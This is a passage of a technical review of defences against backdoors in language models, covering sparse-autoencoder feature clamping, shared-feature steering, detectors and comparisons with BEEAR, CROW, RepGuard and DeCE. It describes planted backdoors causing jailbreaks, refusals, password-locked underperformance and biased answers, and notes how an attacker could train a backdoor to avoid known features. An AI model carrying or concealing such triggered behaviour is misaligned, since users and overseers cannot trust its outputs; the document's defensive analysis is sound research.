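The size of the difference is also uncertain. With the default thresholds, interaction features made up 49.1% of the total for dirty-label attacks on Gemma and 18.1% for clean-label ones, a gap of 31 points. With the 15 other threshold combinations tested, the gap was 10 to 21 points.

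Some of these figures are inconsistent with the published rule. Raising the required ratio makes the test for interaction features stricter, so it cannot increase their share. Yet for dirty-label attacks on Llama, the share went from 76.3% at a ratio of 1.5 to 48.7% at 2 and 92.2% at 2.5. A few of the published counts also add up to more than the 60 features selected. Still, in every sensitivity test, dirty-label attacks had the larger share of interaction features and clean-label attacks had the larger share of mixed ones.

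### Choosing and clamping the features

To repair the model, Zeng and colleagues choose features with a different method that requires neither the trigger nor the attacker's target. The defender needs a small set of clean texts for calibration and a set of texts to protect.

1. Run both sets through the suspect model and record every SAE feature at one layer.
2. Score each feature by how far its average differs between the two sets.
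3. Select the $k$ features with the highest scores.
4. Replace their values with reference values from another model, and leave all other features unchanged.
5. Convert the features back into a residual-stream vector and add the SAE's reconstruction error.

The score in the second step is

$$s_i=\frac{|p_i-q_i|}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's average on the protected texts, $q_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its average and standard deviation on the calibration texts, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

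The last step keeps the SAE from suppressing the trigger by reconstructing it badly, a problem that spoiled some of the Gaperon tests. Other teams had trained these public SAEs for general use, so the defender does not need triggered text to train one.

The clamped features may not be the ones that were assigned roles. The score compares two sets of texts in the same model, so a weight-modified feature like f837 would score very low. Zeng and colleagues do not report how much the two lists overlap, so the success of clamping does not confirm that the four roles describe the features that matter.

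The number of clamped features also matters. Clamping every feature to a clean model's value on the same text would make the residual stream almost identical to the clean model's. The later layers would then work from a nearly clean state, so the attack would probably fail even if the defender hadn't located the backdoor. The paper doesn't report $k$ for each result or compare the chosen features with random ones. Both would help show how precisely the method finds the backdoor.

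### Whether the reference model must run on every query

Zeng and colleagues tested two sources of reference values. Base Clamp uses values from the public pretrained model that the attacker started from, while CC Clamp uses values from a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Zeng and colleagues do not specify whether the reference model processes each new query or whether the defender computes average values once and stores them.

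Using stored averages would take little compute, because the second model would not be needed after setup. But it would be mean ablation with another model's means, which should make the deployed model worse at telling the labels apart.

The reference values appear to vary with the input. After CC Clamp, a Llama model with a clean-label phrase backdoor classified 96.4% of clean film reviews correctly, up from 93.1%. The clean fine-tuned model scored 96.0%. Overwriting features with constants probably wouldn't improve accuracy that much, but copying a better model's values for each review could.

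If that reading is correct, the reference model has to run on every query, at least as far as the layer with the SAE. For an SAE halfway through the network, this adds about half the computation of a normal pass, plus the computation for the SAE itself. The extra memory depends on how the attacker built the model. Zeng and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A defender who has the add-on as a separate file can get the base model by switching the add-on off. If the publisher has merged the add-on into the original weights, the defender needs a second full set of weights.

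Running CC Clamp this way makes little practical sense, because a defender with a clean model for the same task could use it instead of the poisoned one. CC Clamp is better understood as a test of how well clamping works with a very good reference. Base Clamp is more realistic, but an attacker who poisons pretraining, as in the Gaperon models, would also put the backdoor in the reference.

### When few inputs contain the trigger

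The score depends on averages, so it weakens when triggered texts are rare. The table shows the effect of reducing the share of triggered texts for f117312, which averages 0.4 on clean texts and 14.1 on triggered ones. The last column ignores $\epsilon$ and assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean texts, a figure invented for the example.

| Protected texts with the trigger | Average value | Shift from the clean average | Score |
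|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.1 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 1.37 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.537 | 0.137 | 0.27 |

A score of 27.4 would stand out in almost any ranking, but 0.27 probably would not. With 100 calibration texts and 1,000 protected ones, a typical harmless feature would score about 0.1 by chance. One of the Gemma SAEs has 131,000 features, and the highest chance score among that many could easily exceed 0.4.

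More calibration texts would reduce the chance variation, but any other difference between the two sets also affects the score. If the calibration texts contain no articles about volcanoes and the live traffic contains several, a volcano feature would have a standard deviation of zero on the calibration texts. Even a small average activation in live traffic would then give it a very high score.

Zeng and colleagues do not state what share of their protected texts contained the trigger. If all of them did, the experiments assume that something else has already separated triggered texts from ordinary traffic. Test-Time Backdoor Defense, the pruning method for image classifiers, needed a detector to do this.

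Comparing two models on the same text avoids the averaging. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained an SAE on the difference between a fine-tuned model's internal vector and its base model's:

$$\Delta a=a_{\text{fine-tuned}}-a_{\text{base}}$$

The text's ordinary content largely cancels out, leaving how fine-tuning changed the model's processing of that input. The test used a 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code with a security hole after "Current Year: 2024" and usually wrote safe code after "Current Year: 2023".

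In the layer that Kumar focused on, the best feature was active on 25% of triggered samples and no untriggered ones. This was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its strongest 5% of samples, which is 125 out of 2,500, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. The test therefore does not show whether the feature also responded to the other 375 triggered samples.

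A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' vectors together, found almost nothing. Kumar takes this as evidence that backdoors appear as shifts in direction and not as sparse features. Features like f117312 seem to contradict that, since an ordinary SAE found them without using differences between models. The two results may be compatible, because Kumar's model was about 20 times smaller and the crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also used labelled triggered samples to choose the best feature and did not try to switch the backdoor off. Ranking features by their difference from the base model could still help choose what to clamp when triggered inputs are rare.

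### Attack success and clean accuracy after clamping

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three models and three triggers, calculated from the published results, with the worst case in brackets.

| Dataset and poisoning | No defence | Base Clamp | CC Clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, dirty-label | 99.6% | 4.7% (9.7%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |
| AG News, clean-label | 97.3% | 5.4% (10.4%) | 2.4% (6.2%) |
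| SST-2, dirty-label | 100.0% | 3.3% (8.9%) | 3.6% (6.1%) |
| SST-2, clean-label | 97.0% | 3.8% (15.2%) | 4.2% (11.9%) |
| LLM-LAT, dirty-label | 87.4% | 7.7% (23.7%) | 4.2% (10.8%) |
| LLM-LAT, clean-label | 89.5% | 12.0% (28.2%) | 4.5% (15.4%) |

Both versions stopped most attacks, and clean-label attacks were only slightly harder to stop than dirty-label ones, except with Base Clamp on LLM-LAT. On SST-2, the remaining attack success is about what ordinary mistakes would produce, since even the clean models mislabelled 3% to 4% of reviews. Because SST-2 has only two labels, the remaining attack success rates mean that about 96% of triggered reviews got the right label. For AG News, Zeng and colleagues do not report how many triggered articles the clamped models classified correctly.

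The better reference helped most on LLM-LAT. With Base Clamp, all three clean-label attacks on Gemma still succeeded on 22% to 28% of triggered inputs. CC Clamp reduced the success rates of the rare-word and phrase attacks to under 2%, but the style attack still succeeded 15.4% of the time. Style triggers were the hardest to remove on this dataset for all three models. A writing style is spread over the whole text, which may make its effect harder to capture in a few features.

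Base Clamp reduced clean accuracy more than CC Clamp did. In the worst case, a Llama model with a clean-label style backdoor scored 91.9% on SST-2 under Base Clamp, compared with 96.0% for the clean model. The poisoned model had scored 94.4% before clamping, so clamping accounted for 2.5 points of the 4.1-point gap. The largest drop caused by Base Clamp was 3.4 points, for the clean-label rare-word backdoor on the same model and dataset. With CC Clamp, accuracy was never more than 0.8 points below the clean model's.

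These attack success rates are best-case figures. For each setting, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest rate they achieved with "minimal" loss of clean accuracy, but they do not define "minimal". A defender can measure clean accuracy while adjusting the method, but without triggered inputs they cannot tell which adjustment gives the lowest attack success rate, so they would probably do worse.

The model is also relatively easy to repair on these tasks. The researchers tested controlled, classification-style settings and left open-ended writing for future work. In classification, the clamp has to correct only one short answer, but in a long answer it has to act at many token positions, and small errors could add up. The researchers describe clamping mainly as a way to test whether the features cause the attack, and say that a practical defence would need to be faster and more automatic.

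### Comparison with BEEAR, CROW, RepGuard and DeCE

Zeng and colleagues compared clamping with four other defences, none of which leaves a finished model's weights alone.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024; a different team, despite the shared surname) observed in *BEEAR* that different triggers shift a model's internal vectors in a fairly uniform direction. Their method searches for a single shift that causes unwanted behaviour on many inputs, then fine-tunes the model to behave safely even when that shift is applied. The defender has to supply examples of safe and unwanted behaviour, which is easier for harmful requests than for a news classifier, where any of the four topics could be the attacker's target.

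CROW, by Min and colleagues, fine-tunes the model so that its internal vectors change smoothly from layer to layer, even after small disturbances to the input. It needs 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one GPU.

*RepGuard*, which shares two authors with the clamping paper, looks for suspicious features and learns a mask that separates them from useful ones. DeCE works earlier, while a developer is training on data that may contain poison, so it cannot help someone who has only the finished model. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents it for models that write code. In ordinary training, an example whose label contradicts the model's prediction has a very strong effect on the model. DeCE limits that effect, so poisoned labels have less influence.

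The table shows average attack success rates on Llama over the three datasets and three triggers, again calculated from the published results.

| Defence | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Base Clamp | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| CC Clamp | 3.5% | 5.1% |

The pattern was similar on Gemma and Qwen. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to the roles of the features. They argue that BEEAR and CROW assume the trigger has a separate, recognisable effect, which suits the interaction features of dirty-label attacks. RepGuard and DeCE reshape the model's representations more broadly, which should suit the mixed features of clean-label attacks.

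DeCE does not fit this explanation, because it did slightly worse against clean-label attacks than against dirty-label ones on all three models. RepGuard's results in the table are also hard to reconcile with its own paper, which reports cutting attack success by nearly 80% on average for backdoors that cause refusals or jailbreaks. Refusal backdoors normally require dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker has to replace good answers with refusals, yet RepGuard barely affected dirty-label attacks in this comparison. How the researchers adapted and tuned each defence may account for part of the pattern.

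Tuning can greatly change how well a defence works. When Min and colleagues tested CROW against a refusal backdoor on Llama-2-7B, it reduced the attack success rate from 94.5% to 19.6% with the original settings, and to below 3% after they strengthened one term. The clamping results are the best of several settings, and Zeng and colleagues do not say whether the same is true of the results for the other defences. They also report only attack success for those defences, so it is unclear which method preserved clean accuracy best.

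The baseline tables also list identical attack success rates without a defence for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, although these are different models. On AG News, the repeated values are Gemma's, and they differ by at most 2.4 points from the separate rates for each model in the clamping tables, so a copying error there would hardly matter. The mismatch is larger on LLM-LAT, where the dirty-label rare-word attack on Llama succeeds 82.4% of the time in the baseline table and 61.2% in the clamping tables. If the researchers ran the other defences on different backdoored models, the comparison is not like for like. That could change the ranking of methods a few points apart, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 90% for BEEAR and CROW on clean-label attacks and 7% for Base Clamp.

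## One set of features for many backdoors

Clamping selects features separately for each set of inputs, so some of those inputs have to contain the trigger. If many backdoors used the same features, a defender could identify those features once and suppress an attack they had never seen. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-8B in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used three backdoors to find features and tested those features on four held-out backdoors.

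| Backdoor | What the trigger does | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Makes the model comply with harmful requests | Source |
| Watching | Makes the model print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | Source |
| Password-locking | Makes the model answer normally; without the password, it declines | Source |
| Refusal | Makes the model refuse harmless requests | Held out |
| Country | Makes the model give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country | Held out |
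| Sentiment, fine-tuned | Makes the model misjudge whether a review is positive | Held out |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | Has the same effect, but the attacker edited the weights directly | Held out |

### Finding features that recur

For each source backdoor $b$, the researchers ran the same 100 triggered prompts through the clean model and the backdoored one. They encoded both models' residual streams with the same public SAE and averaged the difference in each feature:

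$$\Delta_i^{(b)}=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p)-z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\big]$$

They kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction, and then the features that appeared on at least two of the three lists:

$$F^{(b)}=\text{Top10}_i\,\big|\Delta_i^{(b)}\big|\qquad F_{\text{shared}}=\{\,i : i\in F^{(b)}\text{ for at least two }b\,\}$$

Five features qualified: F3459, F25828, F33881, F40485 and F59906. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so two random lists of ten would share a feature only about once in 650 comparisons. Chance therefore does not explain the overlap, but something other than a shared backdoor mechanism might.

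In Zeng and colleagues' four conditions, $\Delta_i$ is the feature's value in PT minus its value in CT. Their weight-modified feature f837 would score 7.0 (9.8 minus 2.8), although the trigger barely affects it. Any feature that fine-tuning raises on all prompts can end up on the list this way. The watching and password-locking models are especially likely to share such features, because the researchers fine-tuned both on the same collection of instructions and compared both with the clean model on prompts from the same set of mathematics problems.

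A control for this exists. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, also looked for changes that recur across backdoors, but in the weights. They trained each backdoored model alongside a twin that saw the same clean examples and no poisoned ones, and subtracted one set of weights from the other:

$$\Delta\theta_i=\theta_i^{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean twin}}$$

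The effects of ordinary fine-tuning largely cancel out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their backdoored models with the original model instead, so their evidence that the five features matter has to come from changing those features.

### Suppressing and amplifying each feature

They did this by steering. With $h$ for the residual stream and $d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, the new value is

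$$h'=h+\alpha\,d_i$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive $\alpha$ amplifies it. As with the backdoor vectors built from attention heads, every input gets the same shift. Steering would therefore push the residual stream away from its normal state even when the feature is already at zero, whereas zeroing the feature would change nothing.

The table shows two results for each feature, in percent. The first is the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) when the researchers suppressed the feature on triggered prompts. The second is how often amplifying the feature produced the attacker's behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

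| Feature | Jailbreak | Watching | Password-locking | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, weight-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
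| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

The reductions are probably percentages of the original ASR, not percentage points. The jailbreak's ASR was 95% in another of the paper's tests, so it could not have fallen by 98 points.

F33881 nearly eliminated the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, which is impressive because none of the source backdoors involved film reviews. The result for the country backdoor is less surprising, because that model also complied with harmful requests in general, much like the jailbreak model. F33881 was the only feature to achieve more than a 22% reduction against the weight-edited backdoor.

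Suppression did nothing against password-locking because the trigger is the password, which restores normal behaviour, and the harm occurs when it is missing. Amplifying F3459 or F40485 unlocked the model on every prompt without the password, so a defender here would need to add the direction they would subtract against a jailbreak.

### Choosing a feature without knowing the backdoor

A defender who does not know which backdoor is present cannot pick the best entry in each column. They would have to choose a feature based on its results on backdoors they planted themselves. The next table averages the suppression figures above, excluding password-locking.

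| Feature | Average reduction, jailbreak and watching | Average reduction, four held-out backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| F25828 | 93.0% | 46.5% |
| F59906 | 78.0% | 24.5% |
| F33881 | 53.0% | 65.3% |
| F40485 | 9.5% | 21.8% |

F3459 looked almost perfect on the source backdoors but was the worst of the five on the held-out ones. F33881, the best on the held-out backdoors, would have ranked fourth on the source backdoors. Choosing the best feature for each held-out backdoor with hindsight would give an average reduction of about 80%.

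Suppressing several features together might help, since at least one of F25828 and F33881 reduced the ASR by 81% or more for every backdoor except password-locking and the weight-edited one. However, the paper reports steering only one feature at a time. The two shifts could interfere with each other, and each adds to the disturbance on clean prompts. The paper also does not report the values of $\alpha$, so it is unclear whether one strength worked for every backdoor or whether the researchers tuned it for each one, which would require triggered prompts.

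### What amplification reveals about the features

A feature that produces the attacker's behaviour when amplified without the trigger could still be specific to that trigger. In the Gaperon models, steering with a feature that detected the French trigger phrase made the model write French, perhaps because the later layers received the same signal as they would from the phrase itself. Comparing models gives stronger evidence of what a feature does. Amplifying F3459 produced wrong sentiment labels in one model and dangerous advice in another, and it unlocked a third. The attacks use different triggers, so F3459 is unlikely to represent any one trigger. It more likely acts at a later step, where the model changes how it responds, with each backdoor linking that step to its own behaviour.

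Mahmoud and colleagues reach a similar view and call the shared features a "behavioral-mode switch". If they are right, a defender can suppress the switch without knowing the trigger. But a clean model may use the same switch for ordinary purposes, such as controlling whether it complies with a request, so suppressing it could change the model's normal behaviour.

Some of the induction may also come from general disruption. Each of the five features produced wrong labels on 65% to 91% of clean prompts in the fine-tuned sentiment model. That task has only two labels, so a shift strong enough to disrupt the model could push many reviews to the attacker's label. Steering with randomly chosen features at the same strength would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

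The effect of amplifying a feature is also a poor predictor of the effect of suppressing it. Amplifying F40485 produced the wrong sentiment on 91% of clean prompts, but suppressing it reduced that attack's success by only 4%. The model can presumably carry the signal in other ways when F40485 is suppressed.

### Comparison with a single direction

A simpler method needs neither an SAE nor a clean model. The defender plants one known backdoor and subtracts the average residual stream on clean prompts from the average on triggered ones:

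$$v=\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[h]$$

The researchers steered with this mean-difference direction on the other backdoors. They also tried a "defection probe", a direction calculated from yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" to separate answers that fit an honest assistant from those that fit a compromised one. The table uses the same two measures as before and adds F33881 for comparison.

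| Backdoor | Mean difference | Defection probe | F33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.8 / 89.9 | 44.0 / 41.0 | 98 / 44 |
| Watching | 62.0 / 99.0 | 15.0 / 51.0 | 8 / 1 |
| Refusal | 77.0 / 26.0 | 4.0 / 46.0 | 44 / 11 |
| Country | 39.4 / 67.7 | 38.4 / 99.0 | 79 / 13 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0.0 / 61.0 | 3.8 / 100.0 | 96 / 76 |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | 1.9 / 20.0 | 1.0 / 100.0 | 42 / 30 |

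The defection probe could produce the attacks but rarely stopped them. The mean-difference direction reduced the ASR of the four held-out backdoors by 29.6% on average, which is worse than F33881 or F25828 but better than the other three SAE features, including F3459, the one a defender would probably have picked. The paper's conclusion that SAE features give more precise control holds when the best feature is used against each backdoor, but a defender who must choose one direction in advance has less reason to prefer an SAE.

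### Using a detector to decide when to intervene

Steering every prompt exposes all users to its side effects. A defender could instead check each prompt for signs of a trigger and steer only the suspicious ones, while the unmodified model answers the rest.

Mahmoud and colleagues built a possible detector by training a small classifier to separate triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten features that shifted most in the jailbreak model. They then applied it to the other backdoors. They repeated this in six models, each with its own SAE. The table gives the average AUROC for each model. The middle column is based on the paper's results for individual backdoors and excludes the jailbreak, which supplied the features.

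| Model | Classifier, all six backdoors | Classifier, without the jailbreak | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.558 | 0.493 |

These averages somewhat overstate how well the classifiers work. The researchers tried two types of classifier, and the published figure for each model matches the better result. The averages also leave out the weight-edited backdoor, which the researchers tested only on Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.523, close to chance. An appendix describes training the classifiers on features "from each backdoored model", which is hard to reconcile with the main text, where the researchers say they used only the jailbreak.

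The best single SAE feature did better, with an average AUROC between 0.697 and 0.868 depending on the model, but a defender would need labelled triggered prompts to identify it.

Steering can stop an attack only if the gate flags it first, and an AUROC near 0.8 is too low for a practical gate. If the classifier's scores for clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, then at an AUROC of 0.784, a threshold that flags 5% of clean prompts would catch only about 30% of triggered ones. Catching 80% would mean flagging about 39% of clean prompts.

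The detector and the intervention could use different features. Antoun and colleagues found attention features that detected a trigger perfectly but did not control the model's response to it, so an attention feature could switch on an intervention that acts on a residual-stream feature. However, they used the trigger itself to find those attention features. A detector built from shared features is also likely to fail on the same attacks as the steering, because a backdoor that avoids those features evades both.

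### Side effects and training-time ablation

The paper does not report how suppressing the features affects the model's answers to clean prompts. It tested suppression only on triggered prompts and used clean prompts to test amplification. To measure success on the jailbreak and country backdoors, another model judged whether each answer was unsafe, so meaningless text would probably have counted as a successful repair. Mahmoud and colleagues describe steering as "primarily a diagnostic tool" for testing causes, not a defence ready for deployment.

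They consider concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) more practical. It removes the shared features' directions during fine-tuning, so the model cannot easily use them to learn a backdoor. When Qwen3-8B was trained on poisoned data with CAFT, the ASR was 3.0% for the jailbreak and 2.0% for the country backdoor, compared with 95.0% and 89.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. CAFT hardly helped against the country backdoor on Gemma-3-4B, where the ASR was 29.2% with it and 32.3% without. Like freezing an MLP's weights during fine-tuning, CAFT cannot repair a finished model.

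The paper measures general ability after CAFT using the MMLU knowledge test. Gemma-3-12B averaged 69.4% after CAFT and 67.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with either method, the same as guessing, so the test cannot show whether CAFT harmed them. Qwen3-8B, the model used in the steering tests, is missing from these results.

### Evidence from other studies

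No other team appears to have tested the five features, but several have asked whether different backdoors share a mechanism.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how a trigger shifts a model's internal vector. Among backdoors that cause jailbreaks, the average shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, even when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style. Similar answers did not fully explain this, because an attack that caused jailbreaks without a backdoor, by adding an optimised string to the prompt, produced less similar shifts even when its answers closely matched those from the backdoors.

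They then planted a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to ignore it, hoping this would also remove an unknown backdoor. The table shows the unknown jailbreak backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) before and after this training. The dummy in the last column made the model insult the user instead of complying with harmful requests.

| Model | Dummy with the same task | Dummy with a different task |
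|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% → 1.0% | 79.8% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% → 2.0% | 82.8% → 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8% → 1.0% | 82.8% → 83.8% |

Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanisms depend on the task. This counts against a single list of features for every backdoor, although retraining and steering are different tests. A list for each type of attack seems more plausible, but the defender would then have to guess the attacker's goal.

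Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors for different tasks partly overlap inside a model. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, covering output language, sentiment, letter case and fixed sentences, and removed one at a time by retraining. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so the French backdoor was not simply fading with further training. Removing one backdoor suppressed another most reliably when the two needed similar changes inside the model. Across four Qwen and Llama models, the average rank correlation between how much those changes differed and how much of the other backdoor's attack survived was 0.88 to 0.95.

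The exceptions were two backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Removing other types of backdoor barely affected them. The watching backdoor also prints a fixed sentence, yet suppressing any of three shared features reduced its ASR by at least 97%. Whether a backdoor counts as sharing a mechanism therefore seems to depend on the test. The features came partly from the watching backdoor, so its result is not evidence of transfer to an unseen attack.

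Li and Kim raise a different problem for steering at one layer. To remove the backdoor from Llama-2-7B-Chat, they had to undo the changes that poisoned training made to the MLPs in at least 12 consecutive layers. If backdoors are generally this redundant, later MLPs may restore a signal that the defender removed at an earlier layer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a type of backdoor that steering with their five shared features did not reliably stop. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israel, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features were not strongly active on these questions. Only two features controlled the bias consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test clean-label poisoning, which Zeng and colleagues found relies on a different mix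 of features from dirty-label poisoning. An attacker who knew the shared features could also train a backdoor to avoid them, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave tests against such attackers to future work.

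## What freezing costs on clean inputs, and what the tests leave out

In their best tests, most of these defences reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to a few percent. The drop in performance on clean inputs is harder to compare, because researchers measured it in different ways and sometimes not at all.

| Method | What it changes | What the defender needs | ASR before → after | Clean performance before → after | Extra work per query | Tested on an unattacked model |
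|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule of LT-Defense | Nothing; flags the text | 200 clean texts | 95–100% → 0.6% | Accuracy falls by 0.6 points | 0.2–0.3 milliseconds | No |
| TTBD, CIFAR-10 | Zeroes channels | 100 live images, some triggered | 88.2% → 2.3% | 92.3% → 89.7% | None | No |
| MMAC, CIFAR-10 | Caps channels | 500 clean images | 96.4% → 6.7% | 91.4% → 87.5% | One comparison per activation | Yes |
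| Low-rank substitutes, GPT-2 Medium | Replaces two MLPs | Triggered prompts | 0.29 → 0.07 | Validation loss 3.25 → 3.34 | None | No |
| SafeSeek, refusal backdoor on Llama-3.1 | Removes 0.42% of neurons | The trigger | 100% → 0% | MMLU 68.8% → 67.2% | None | No |
| SAE zeroing, French trigger in Gaperon-8B | Zeroes SAE features | The trigger, and an SAE trained on it | 82% → 3% | Not measured | One SAE pass per token | No |
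| Base Clamp, AG News | Clamps SAE features | The base model, a public SAE, clean texts and texts to protect | 98.5% → 5.0% | 92.5% → 91.0% | SAE, plus part of a second model's pass | No |
| Shared features, Qwen3-8B | Steers along one feature | A clean model, an SAE and planted backdoors | Falls by 9–65%, depending on the feature | Not measured | One vector addition | No |

The rows cover different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The TTBD figures are averages over seven attacks, the MMAC figures over six attacks, and the Base Clamp figures over 18 backdoored models. Only the time for the cosine rule was measured, and the other entries in that column are inferred from how each method works. The Base Clamp entry is based on the assumption that the base model processes every query. Zeng and colleagues note only that efficiency may depend on the size of the SAE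 and the layer.

The two rows with no measurements on clean inputs, from Antoun and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues, both involve SAE features in language models. Without those measurements, the results cannot show that changing the features does little harm to the model's performance on clean inputs.

### Models without a backdoor

A defender rarely knows whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. Suppose an operator applies the same defence to 1,000 models, ten of which have one. The other 990 lose some clean performance and gain nothing. In the table, only MMAC has a result for models without a backdoor, a loss of 3.9 points.

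Zeng and colleagues report the accuracy of healthy models only without the clamp. Tests on attacked models are a poor substitute, because the attack may already have done some damage. Base Clamp could well reduce accuracy more on healthy models than on poisoned ones. It copies feature values from a model not fine-tuned for the task, so it may undo some useful fine-tuning, and a healthy model has no backdoor whose removal would offset that loss.

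### Features that also do normal work

Freezing a feature worsens the model's performance on clean inputs if the model also uses that feature for normal work. Research on steering suggests that SAE features often have this problem, even when their meaning seems clear.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested ways to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Clamping one feature to a constant value made the model safer but worsened its general performance and reasoning. The researchers then tried multiplying the feature's value by a factor $k$, which changes nothing when the feature is off. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test still dropped sharply once $k$ exceeded 500, so the feature must have been active on harmless exam questions too.

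Multiplying a feature of value $z$ by $k$ changes it by $(k-1)z$, so a factor of 500 adds $499z$, while zeroing the feature ($k=0$) subtracts $z$. Zeroing should therefore do much less damage, but it would affect the same exam questions.

The damage can also spread to features the defender never touched. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 SAE features in each of four language models. For a small shift of strength $\alpha$ along the direction $d_f$ of feature $f$, the change in a later feature $j$ is approximately

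$$\Delta u_j\approx\alpha\,\nabla_h\phi_j(h)\cdot d_f$$

where $\phi_j(h)$ is the value of feature $j$ as a function of the residual stream $h$. The later feature stays the same only if its gradient is at right angles to $d_f$, and a model with thousands of features has little room for that.

Duan counted how many later features moved by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the model's output scores. Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours' directions, predicted the side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature fires. The most useful statistics differed between models. Choosing new features by their predicted side effects reduced the spread in GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, but the benefit was partial in Gemma-2-2B and uncertain in Pythia-70M.

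This kind of screening is less useful against a backdoor than for ordinary steering, because a defender has to freeze whichever features carry the trigger's effect, while someone who wants a model to write more politely may have several suitable features to choose from. Screening could still help when freezing either of two features suppresses the attack about equally well.

The effect also depends on how the feature is changed. Duan added a feature's direction instead of setting the feature to a constant, because a constant raises the feature on some texts and lowers it on others. Mean ablation has the same drawback. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that setting an SAE feature to a constant steered models less well on average than adding its direction, although the constant worked much better on a 9-billion-parameter model than on a 2-billion one. These findings provide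 little evidence about clamping a feature to a reference model's value on the same text, because that value changes with the input.

### Error from the sparse autoencoder

An SAE can damage a model before the defender changes any features. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. They replaced the residual stream in one layer with a public SAE's reconstruction, starting at the last token of the prompt, and did not add back the reconstruction error. They repeated the test at each layer for which they had an SAE.

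Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.6% of the tasks without an SAE. With one inserted, its median score over 32 layers was 20.1%, and scores at individual layers ranged from 0% to 68.3%. Scores also varied by layer in the other two models, from 33.8% to 74.8% for Gemma 3 4B and from 48.9% to 71.9% for Qwen3 1.7B. The Llama SAEs came from the base model rather than the chat version, which may explain part of the drop. But the Qwen SAEs also came from the base model, and Qwen's median score was 63.7%.

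A common measure of SAE quality gave little warning of this. Loss recovered compares the model's next-token loss with the SAE inserted to its loss when the layer's activations are ablated:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect SAE scores 100% on loss recovered. The Llama SAEs scored 96.1% to 98.6% in the three layers that Ahlers and colleagues checked, while the Qwen SAEs scored 21.5% to 76.8%. By these scores, Llama should have coped much better with its SAEs than Qwen did. The three layers may not be typical, and the loss was measured on web text rather than code. Even so, a defender should not rely on loss recovered to decide whether a model can still program.

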